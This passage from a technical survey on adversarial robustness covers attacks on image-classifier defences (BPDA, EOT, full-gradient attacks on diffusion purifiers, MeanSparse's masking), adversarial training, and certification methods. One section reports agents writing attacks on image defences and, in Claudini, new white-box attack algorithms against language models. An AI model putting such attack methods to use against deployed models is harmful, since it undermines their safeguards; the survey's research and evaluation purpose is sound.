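| PGD with gradients through the defence | 78.84% | 8.72% | 11.83% | 35.88% |

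The unaware attacker computes gradients of the classifier alone. The two BPDA attackers can run the defence but can't differentiate it, so one computes gradients as if it did nothing and the other trains a network to imitate it. Only the attacker in the last row has gradients through the defence itself.

That attacker does worst against Hyperprior. Räber and colleagues replaced the defence's gradient with random numbers and ran 400 steps, which left 79.22% accuracy, compared with 78.92% using the real gradient. The real gradient therefore helped the attack little more than random numbers did. An evaluator who ran only ordinary white-box PGD would rank Hyperprior as the best defence in the table, although it is the worst under a suitable attack. Against HiFiC and CRDR, however, the real gradients work better than both substitutes. No single attack gives the lowest accuracy for every defence,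 so an evaluator has to try several.

Räber and colleagues conclude that compression helps if the decompressed images are realistic, meaning they look like natural photographs with plausible detail filled in. They tested CRDR at low and high realism and found that the realistic version was more robust. Increasing the attack from 10 to 400 steps at the same budget cut the realistic version's accuracy from 36.10% to 19.22% and the other's from 16.24% to 7.68%, so ten steps are too few to measure robustness well. Realism does seem to make attacks harder, but little robustness remains at the standard budget of 8/255, where the realistic version kept 6.46% accuracy and the other 1.52%. Adding realistic compression to leading adversarially trained networks made all of them less accurate.

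Knowing the defence helps an attacker just as much on larger images. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that work from images of web-shop pages. Against an attacker who didn't know about the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added random noise. An adaptive attack, using BPDA for the compression and EOT for the noise, reduced these to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but for each defence the uncertainty ranges for the two kinds of attacker don't overlap.

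### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. As a purifier, it first adds enough noise to an image to mask the adversarial perturbation, then removes the noise to recover a clean image. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives three reasons why AutoAttack fails against this defence: gradients vanish or explode over the many steps, the process is random, and backpropagation needs a lot of memory because it normally stores intermediate values from every step.

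Because of these difficulties, most early evaluations treated BPDA as the strongest white-box attack. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this and compared BPDA with attacks that use the full gradient. The evaluation of the defence DiffPure had already gone beyond BPDA by estimating the gradient with a low-memory method, but the estimate depended on the accuracy of a numerical solver.

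In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) compute the exact gradient by saving only the image and the random noise at each step. During the backward pass, they recompute, differentiate and discard one step at a time. This takes more computation, but the memory needed no longer grows with the number of steps. They attack with Auto-PGD, using EOT over 20 draws.

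DiffPure's original evaluation reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Du and colleagues' attack reduced this to 42.75% on the same type of defence, and to 35.29% on a version built with a different diffusion model. A purifier based on an energy-based model, another kind of generative model, had only 6.08% robust accuracy. BPDA, which had exposed weaknesses in many earlier defences, was too weak against some of these purifiers. Its approximate gradient is helpful when the exact gradient is useless, but can make the attack weaker if the exact gradient is good and just takes a lot of computation.

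Randomness can also make a defence look weaker than it is. A random classifier sometimes makes mistakes by chance, so an evaluator who checks many candidate images and stops at the first error will credit the attack with some of those mistakes. Du and colleagues instead purify each finished image 50 times and average the results. *DiffAttack* reported that its attack left 46.88% accuracy on the first type of diffusion purifier, but they measured 61.57% when they ran its code with their own scoring. The exact gradient therefore made more difference than the published figures suggest.

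Some evaluations still use weaker attacks. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, cites evidence that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion purification and that PGD with EOT is a stronger test. It uses AutoAttack with full gradients anyway, to allow a fair comparison with adversarially trained networks, but that comparison is fair only if AutoAttack is equally effective against both kinds of defence.

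### MeanSparse and a gain of two points

Obfuscation doesn't have to be dramatic to change a ranking. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, add a small operation to a network that has already had adversarial training. Inside the network, each channel of values has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ over the training set. For a value a, the operation returns

- μ, if a is within ασ of μ
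- a, otherwise

With μ = 0.5, σ = 0.2 and α = 0.25, every value from 0.45 to 0.55 becomes 0.5. Amini and colleagues reason that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. They report higher accuracy under AutoAttack for several leading networks, including a record on CIFAR-10, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

The operation is flat around the mean, so its derivative there is zero. If the values were normally distributed, α = 0.25 would block the gradient for about a fifth of them wherever the operation appears. Amini and colleagues knew that this would interfere with training, because values are most common near the mean, so they added the operation after training. But the zero derivatives also block the gradients that an attacker needs.

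RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, shows the effect by listing the same adversarially trained network with and without the operation.

| | Original network | With MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 75.22% | 75.13% |
| AutoAttack | 42.67% | 44.78% |
| Lowest accuracy under any known attack | 42.66% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appears to add 2.11 points. Running both of AutoAttack's versions of Auto-PGD with BPDA, which lets the gradient pass through the flat region, lowers the network's accuracy by 2.53 points to 42.25%. That is about 250 more errors in 10,000 images, and it leaves the network slightly below the one it was meant to improve. The two evaluations use the same weights, budget and basic attack algorithm, and differ only in the backward pass.

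Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, didn't find the extra errors. Values outside the flat region still pass their gradients on, which may be why AutoAttack came within three points of the adapted attack. The small gap makes this kind of masking hard to notice. Improvements near the top of a leaderboard are often only a point or two, so a defence that slightly weakens the standard attack can look like progress.

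### Agents that write the attack

Designing an attack for each new defence takes expert time, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code for 51 implementations of published image defences. An agent counted as breaking a defence if it reduced accuracy to below half of the accuracy on clean images. In March 2025, the two best agents broke 13% of the defences using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 21% using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 24 simplified versions written as exercises for students, the same agents broke 75% and 54% respectively.

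The agents worked in stages, which shows where they got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, found a useful one-step attack on 13 and completed a PGD attack on 11. When it couldn't make a defence differentiable, the cause was nearly always an operation that had no easy smooth substitute. One agent wrote a backward pass that returned the sum of the pixel values, which PGD can follow but which contains no information about the class. Some failures were unrelated to gradients, such as those on the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. No agent broke any of these, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

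By July 2025, the published version of the benchmark, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, reported 30% for Claude Opus 4 and 37% for the best combination of agents. These results are out of date, since all of the models involved are well over a year old. In *Claudini* (2026), newer agents, including Claude Code, repeatedly wrote and tested white-box attacks on language models, and produced new algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods. Those algorithms are general attacks on language models, so their results don't provide an updated success rate for breaking individual image defences.

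## How adversarial training uses PGD

Most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke obstructed the gradient and left the classifier as vulnerable as before. Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. Mądry and colleagues write its aim as one formula:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The average runs over the training images x and their labels y. The maximum inside the brackets is the attack. The minimum outside is ordinary training, except that each image contributes the highest loss in its norm ball. This is called a min-max or saddle-point problem, a type that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s.

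The formula doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. It takes the maximum loss over every point in the ball, so a network for which its value is low resists attackers with any level of access. If the maximum loss for an image is below log 2, or about 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability everywhere in the ball, and no adversarial example exists within the budget. PGD can't prove this, because the highest loss it finds may not be the maximum.

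### One training step

Training goes through the images in batches. For each batch, with K attack steps and a learning rate η:

```
δ ← perturbation found by K steps of PGD        # attack, θ fixed
h ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
θ ← θ − η · h                                   # update, δ fixed
```

In practice, h is the average over the batch. In this version, the network never trains on the unmodified images.

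Unlike in PubDef, the attack has to run again for every batch, because each weight update changes which perturbations work. One random start per image is enough, because the network trains on each image again in every epoch (a full pass through the training data) and the attack starts from a new point each time.

Wong, Rice and Kolter estimate in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that training with K attack steps typically takes K times as long as standard training. On their hardware, Mądry's CIFAR-10 recipe took nearly three and a half days.

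### How the threat model enters training

The norm and ε, which the defender chooses before training, determine which images the network learns from. The number and size of the PGD steps determine how close those images come to the worst case. The defender always has white-box access because it is attacking its own network.

The weights can adapt closely to these choices. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each of those filters outputs zero for any pixel below some threshold. If a pixel is more than ε below the threshold, no permitted change can affect the filter's output. The network's accuracy fell sharply at budgets slightly above the training value of 0.3, possibly because the thresholds were tuned to that value.

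### Danskin's theorem

The weight update treats δ as a constant, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives conditions under which this is correct. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss in the ball around one image. Suppose that the loss has a gradient in θ that varies continuously with θ and δ, and that a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum. Then

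∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y), with δ* held fixed

A small change in the weights may also move δ*, but this has a negligible effect on the loss because δ* is already at the maximum.

We can check this with the two-value "image" from earlier, (0.5, 0.2), using weights (2, −1) and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15. The worst score in the ball is w·x − 0.5 − 0.15‖w‖₁, and its derivative with respect to the weights is (0.5 − 0.15, 0.2 + 0.15) = (0.35, 0.35). PGD ended at the image (0.35, 0.35). The derivative of a linear score with respect to its weights is the input, so the gradient at PGD's image is the same.

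Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions because common layers such as ReLU and max-pooling have kinks where the derivative doesn't exist. Mądry and colleagues reasonably reply that training will almost never land exactly on a kink.

PGD also finds local maxima instead of the global one. The theorem can be applied to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. This shows that a small enough update reduces the loss at the adversarial example PGD found, but the loss could still rise at another peak. Experiments have found many separate peaks of similar height around each image, so this is a real possibility. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply and relies on adversarial training's good results in practice.

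Another problem arises when several perturbations tie for the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that the gradient at any one of them, if nonzero, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false. In Cevher's counterexample, the loss is wδ, with one weight w and with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |w|. At w = 0, every δ gives the same loss. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the update lowers w below zero and raises |w|. The original proof had shown only that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss. If that loss were smooth, moving the opposite way would lower it, but |w| rises in both directions from zero.

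Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that applies the theorem correctly, and it improved robustness faster early in training. But PGD training still gave better results on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales internal values, which they say current theory can't explain. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved that alternating between the best attack and the best response may never converge, even for a linear classifier. The case for the update is therefore mostly experimental. The loss on adversarial examples falls steadily during training, and the finished networks withstand attacks they weren't trained on.

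### Mądry's results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale and seven PGD steps of size 2. They trained the same wide network in three ways.

| Training | Unmodified images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

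PGD training raised accuracy under the strongest attack in the table from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 7.9 points. The trained network was less accurate against 20-step PGD than against the 7-step PGD used in training, but the training still helped against the longer attack.

FGSM training failed completely. The resulting network classified FGSM images more accurately than unmodified ones, which suggests that the perturbations revealed the correct label. FGSM uses that label to compute each perturbation, and its single step produces a narrow range of patterns, so a network can learn to recognise the label from the pattern, an effect known as label leaking. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM works better as a training attack at small perturbation budgets, where the loss is close to linear and a single step gives a result close to PGD's.

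### Fast training and catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues found that a random start could make FGSM training effective. They trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested it with 50-step PGD from ten starts.

| Training attack | Unmodified images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
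| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

"Fast Is Better than Free" reports that adversarial training with FGSM reached 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes, compared with 83 hours for Mądry's recipe. Most of the speedup came from using a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a faster learning-rate schedule. With the same changes, seven-step PGD reached 45% in 17 minutes, so FGSM itself made training less than three times as fast. The best FGSM network in the paper's comparison was also 4.6 percentage points less robust than the best PGD network.

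The two failures in the table happen suddenly. Wong and colleagues named the effect catastrophic overfitting. FGSM training makes the network moderately robust at first, then its accuracy under PGD drops to zero. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded one such collapse around epoch 23. Within an epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone monitoring only that figure would have missed the collapse.

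They also compared the input gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The average cosine of the angle between them fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so gradients that had pointed almost the same way became nearly perpendicular. Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss only where the attack's single step lands, and the network can achieve this by bending the loss surface so that the step misses the region of high loss. PGD can follow the bend because it takes smaller steps. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes this bending as gradient masking that the network learns during training.

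A very small network can do the same thing. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter became an edge detector that greatly amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation is better over short distances. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did almost as well as the random-start version, at 45.35% against 45.60%, when they stopped training both before any collapse. Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD training example into a corner of the ball, which removed most of the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared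 with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.

Random starts can delay catastrophic overfitting but don't reliably prevent it. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, they prevented a collapse at budgets up to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalises disagreement between nearby gradients. It prevented collapse at budgets as large as 32/255, but made FGSM training about three times slower, which uses up much of the time saved by avoiding PGD. On ImageNet, a random start led to a collapse at 6/255, while plain FGSM did not. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists catastrophic overfitting among the field's four main challenges.

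### Network size

A robust classifier has to separate the norm balls around the training images, not just the images themselves, which can require a much more complicated decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues found that very small MNIST networks could learn to classify digits accurately with standard training, but learned to give the same answer for every image when trained on PGD examples.

On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but its robust accuracy only from 43.7% to 45.8%. Widening had a much larger effect on the training images, where the average loss on adversarial versions fell from 1.11 to 0.02. A loss of 0.02 corresponds to a typical probability of about 98% for the correct class. The wide network had learned to resist attacks on its training images, but under attack it still misclassified more than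 half of the test images.

### Robust overfitting

Longer training can make this gap worse. In robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then declines, even as the network keeps improving on the training images. In Cevher's lecture notes, a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 46.74% accuracy under ten-step PGD at its best and 39.90% at the end of training. Its accuracy on unmodified images fell by only half a point, so testing on those alone would barely have shown the decline.

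Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this decline is gradual, it affects multi-step training, and the attack used in training still works. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign prevented the sudden collapse through 200 epochs but didn't stop a slight decline in robustness.

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) recommends early stopping, which involves attacking a held-out set of images throughout training and keeping the weights that perform best on them. These validation images have to be separate from the test set, or the choice of weights will use information from the test.

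### TRADES and other training losses

Zhang and colleagues introduced the TRADES loss in 2019 to give the defender control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy. They divide robust error into two parts: images that the network gets wrong without an attack, and images that it gets right but that have an adversarial example in the ball. In the earlier example of 1,000 test images, these parts were 10% and 30%. TRADES has a term for each:

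L(θ, x, y) + β · max KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another. The first term is small when the model classifies the unmodified image correctly, and the second is small when the attack barely changes the model's output. A larger β puts more weight on the second term. For the cat picture with logits 4, 3 and 0, the first term is 0.33. If an attack swaps the top two logits, the divergence is 0.46, so with β = 5 the total is about 2.6.

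*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) attributes robust overfitting to using the same loss for attack and defence. Raising cross-entropy doesn't always bring an image closer to misclassification. The paper's method, BETA, attacks each wrong class in turn using the margin, picks the strongest result, and trains on it with cross-entropy.

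Cevher's notes compare these methods under five attacks. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across the five attacks, at the best point in training and at the end. PGD, TRADES and BETA used ten-step attacks in training.

| Training | Unmodified images, best point | Under attack, best point | Under attack, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.96% | 40.30% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
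| TRADES | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| BETA | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |

TRADES was about a point better than PGD training against ten-step PGD, but that advantage disappeared under the strongest attack. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, reports a similar tie, with a robust error of 43.2% for PGD training near its best point and 43.4% for TRADES, which also depended on early stopping. BETA nearly eliminated the decline, but its best result was less than a point above that of PGD training with early stopping, which takes much less compute.

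### Synthetic data and the scaling law

Adding training images improves robustness more than changing the loss does. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now use image generators to make millions more. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained their best network on 500 million samples, with about one real image for every seven synthetic ones. They used ten-step PGD and TRADES with β = 5. The network reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. Mądry's released network scores 44.04% under the same attack.

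To find out how to spend a fixed amount of computation, they trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted this formula to the loss:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. A, B, E and the exponents are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains as a floor, which is higher when the synthetic images are poorer. E was 0.56 for one of the best generators and 0.48 for hypothetical images as good as real ones.

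According to the formula, network size and dataset size should increase at roughly the same rate when the synthetic data is good, and the previous record-holder was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, using more data and the same total computation. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a percentage point above the larger network.

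At larger scales, predicted robust accuracy levels off near 90%, which is also the paper's estimate of human accuracy on the attacked images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips of the time. The paper's best network used a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extends the curve by a factor of almost a billion. A forecast that far beyond the data could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and it assumes that architectures and training methods stay the same. The forecast is good evidence against relying on scale alone, but it doesn't rule out reaching human accuracy with a better algorithm.

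### Current records and the cost in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from *RobustBench* with ordinary classifiers in July 2026. The table shows the most robust model in each category and the best ordinary model on the same dataset.

| Dataset and budget | Robust model, clean | Robust model, AutoAttack | Ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
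| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, whose apparent gain on CIFAR-100 vanished under an attack adapted to it. The CIFAR-10 leader has the same architecture as Bartoldson's best network, which doesn't use MeanSparse. The leader scores 75.28% and Bartoldson's network 73.71%, but this 1.57-point lead is smaller than the gain that vanished on CIFAR-100, so it is weak evidence of progress.

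The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. More recent papers often test their ideas on much smaller networks, trained with a recipe close to Mądry's. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* trains with ten PGD steps at 8/255, and its baseline network reaches 85.04% clean accuracy and 44.28% under AutoAttack. Its method raises accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack, so most of the gain does not carry over to the stronger attack.

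Robust models are still much less accurate on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model has an error rate of 6.4%, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model. Some of this gap comes from differences in architecture. Bunzel matched 41 of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ category with ordinary models of identical architecture, and the average accuracy gap was 7.9 points, the same as in Mądry's experiment.

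Researchers disagree about what causes the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and about how to train on images close to the decision boundary. Some methods give these images more weight, while others give them less weight or a smaller budget. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified training images whose predictions an attack could change with a tenth of the usual budget, and used only that smaller budget when training on them. Clean accuracy improved and robust accuracy barely changed. Doing the same to the other images greatly reduced robustness. This suggests that standard adversarial training loses some clean accuracy for no benefit by training for full robustness on images where the network can't learn it. Wang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a mismatch between distances in the image and distances in the network's internal representation, but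 the experiment also fits a simpler explanation, that full-budget attacks on these images just add noise to training.

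## What robust accuracy proves and what a certificate proves

Robust accuracy measures how often an adversarially trained network withstood the attacks that were tried. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the network also needs to know whether untried attacks would work. Mądry and colleagues argued that their min-max formula could show this, because a small adversarial loss "gives a guarantee that no allowed attack will fool the network".

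That is true if the adversarial loss is the exact maximum over the norm ball, but the formula averages over images, so a few images can have a large loss even when the average is small. A misclassified image has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the exact maximum losses average ρ, then at most a share ρ/0.69 of the images can have an adversarial example. With an average of 0.02, that is 2.9%.

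Mądry's wide CIFAR-10 network reached an average loss of 0.02 on attacked training images, but this doesn't prove that 97% of them are safe. That guarantee depends on the maximum loss for each image, and the losses PGD found may be lower than the maximum. PGD finds the exact maximum on a linear model, so the guarantee holds there, but adversarial training doesn't compute that maximum for a deep network.

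### Lower and upper bounds

PGD gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Other methods give an upper bound, as De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets out:

loss at the point PGD finds ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from a proven bound

For accuracy the order reverses. Take the test images that a network classifies correctly and sort them into three groups:

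- **Broken:** an attack has found an adversarial example.
- **Proved:** a proof rules out every adversarial example in the ball.
- **Undecided:** the attacks failed, and so did the attempt at a proof.

The true robust accuracy counts all the proved images, none of the broken ones and an unknown number of the undecided ones. Therefore

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

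and the undecided images make up the whole gap between the two ends.

White-box access helps an evaluator break images that were undecided, which lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy. No number of failed attacks can prove an image robust. Most proofs also need the model's weights, but they use them in a calculation that covers the whole perturbation ball at once, so the result holds regardless of what the attacker knows or what attacks people invent later.

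The two bounds can be close. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network for certification and proved that its robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 was at least 93.32%. Their own attacks reduced its accuracy to 96.38%, and Croce and Hein later reduced it to 93.96% with AutoAttack. Only 64 of the 10,000 test digits are neither proved robust nor broken by AutoAttack, so no future attack within that budget can lower the figure by more than 0.64 points. Nearly all of AutoAttack's result came from Square Attack, which uses no gradients and reduced accuracy to 93.97% on its own. The best gradient-based attack reduced it to 94.88%.

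A proof of this kind shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate only guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the ball. Certified accuracy therefore counts an image only if the prediction is both certified and correct. The paper also distinguishes robustness from certifiability. A linear classifier is easy to certify but may have tiny margins, and a deep network may resist every attack even if no one can prove it.

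### Exact verification

To prove that an image has no adversarial example, a verifier looks for the smallest value in the ball of the correct logit minus the wrong one, for each wrong class. If all of these minimums are positive, the proof is complete.

Researchers mostly apply exact verification to networks with ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input (off) and pass a positive input through unchanged (on). If a unit's input could have either sign within the ball, mixed-integer programming gives that unit a variable that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). Once the verifier fixes all these variables, the network is linear and the smallest margin is easy to find, but 50 such units allow about 10¹⁵ combinations.

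Modern verifiers use branch and bound to avoid checking most combinations. They fix one unit at a time and compute a quick lower bound on the margin for all the remaining combinations. If the bound is positive, they can discard them all. This still takes exponential time in the worst case. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network.

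Given unlimited time, an exact verifier returns either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example for every image. In practice, researchers set a time limit. De Palma allowed 600 seconds per image. With that limit, verification took an estimated three hours for the CIFAR-10 test set at 8/255 and two weeks for 50,000 small ImageNet images at 1/255, even though the networks had been trained to be easy to verify.

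The proof also applies to an idealised network with exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds its results. Jung and Szyller cite earlier work in which numerical errors led to violations of certified robustness that an attacker could exploit.

### Interval and linear bounds

Interval bound propagation uses less computation because it bounds the minimum instead of finding it exactly. It starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel can take and computes lower and upper bounds for each unit in the next layer. It continues layer by layer until it has a range for every logit. If the lower bound of the correct logit is above the upper bound of every other logit, the image is certified.

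The ranges that interval arithmetic computes are usually too wide. Suppose a pixel value can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, two units each copy it, and the score is the first unit minus the second plus 0.1. The copies cancel, so the true score is always 0.1. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they could vary separately, so it computes a lowest score of 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1. The image is robust, but the method can't prove it. These errors build up from layer to layer, so the bounds for a deep network can be very loose.

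Linear bounds preserve more of the connection because they place each unit between two linear functions of the input. In this example, the copies cancel and the bounds give the correct score of 0.1. Where a ReLU could be on or off, linear bounds enclose its bend between two straight lines, which again loses some precision. If either method fails to certify an image, that image remains undecided.

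Researchers can also train a network to make these bounds tight. Certified training minimises the loss computed from the bounds, where adversarial training minimises the loss at the point PGD finds. Surprisingly, the loose interval bounds have worked better for this than the tighter linear ones. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite an explanation: tighter bounds make the training objective less continuous and so harder to optimise. The best recent methods mix the two kinds of training, for example with the loss

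(1 − α) · PGD loss + α · interval loss

The mixture is not itself an upper bound on the worst-case loss. A verifier has to supply the proof after training.

### Limiting how fast the logits can change

Another approach builds the guarantee into the network. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Under ℓ∞, a perturbation of size ε can then lower the correct logit by at most Lε and raise another by at most Lε, so the prediction can't change while

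ε < (correct logit − largest other logit) / 2L

For the cat picture with logits 4, 3 and 0, the gap between the top two logits is 1. The certificate would reach ε = 0.5 if L were 1, but only 0.0005, about an eighth of one brightness step, if L were 1,000.

Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid L for a standard feed-forward network, but Brau and colleagues say the result is typically far too pessimistic to be useful. Designers instead build each layer so that its constant is at most 1, then train for large gaps between the logits. Computing the certificate takes a single forward pass, so a working system can do it for every prediction. The restriction rules out some popular designs, including the standard attention layers that transformers rely on, which have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable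 to those of convolutional networks.

For a certificate, the limit on how much the output can change has to hold everywhere in the ball. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, penalise a network when random noise around a training image changes its output too much. Their best MNIST model kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.20, where the unconstrained models collapsed. But random samples can miss the worst direction, as they can in an attack, so they describe this robustness as empirical and don't claim a certificate.

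### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with a related one that is easier to certify. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value, runs the base network on each copy and returns the class with the most votes. A small perturbation barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much. If the winning class's true share of the vote is at least p, and p is above one half, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

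R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Jung and Szyller use σ = 0.25. With p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.32.

Nobody can run the network on every possible noisy copy, so p has to be estimated from a sample. Jung and Szyller use 10,000 copies per image and accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting p too high, so up to ten in every 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if the network gives all 10,000 copies the same label, the sample establishes only that p is at least 99.93%, which gives a radius of about 0.80. For a small colour image, the largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside that ℓ2 ball has a budget of about 3.7/255, less than half the usual budget.

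The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base network remains as easy to attack as before, so a company that certified the smoothed version but deployed the base network to save time would have no guarantee. But the method needs only the base network's predictions, so it works for networks of any design, including ones too large for an exact verifier.

### What verifiers prove about PGD-trained networks

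De Palma trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and tried to verify it at 8/255. The network kept 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a limit of 600 seconds per image, the verifier proved none of the first 500 test images robust. Running it for the full 600 seconds on each of the roughly 4,160 images that AutoAttack failed to break would take 29 days.

A network with a certified accuracy of 0% may still be robust on some images. All the images that survived AutoAttack are undecided, so the true robust accuracy is only known to lie between 0% and 41.62%. Smaller perturbation budgets raise certified accuracy only slightly. At 2/255, the verifier certified 1.2% for a similar network that kept 73.26% under AutoAttack.

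Melis and colleagues also tried to verify PGD-trained networks on three datasets, but with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, they could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images in each. Ten images are too few to show that the rate is zero. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, De Palma's verifier certified 17.4% of 500 images for a PGD-trained network at 1/255. At that rate, a sample of ten would contain no successes about 15% of the time.

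Both papers then used the PGD-trained network as a teacher for a second network that also trained on interval bounds. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 with those of SortNet, an earlier design with a built-in Lipschitz limit.

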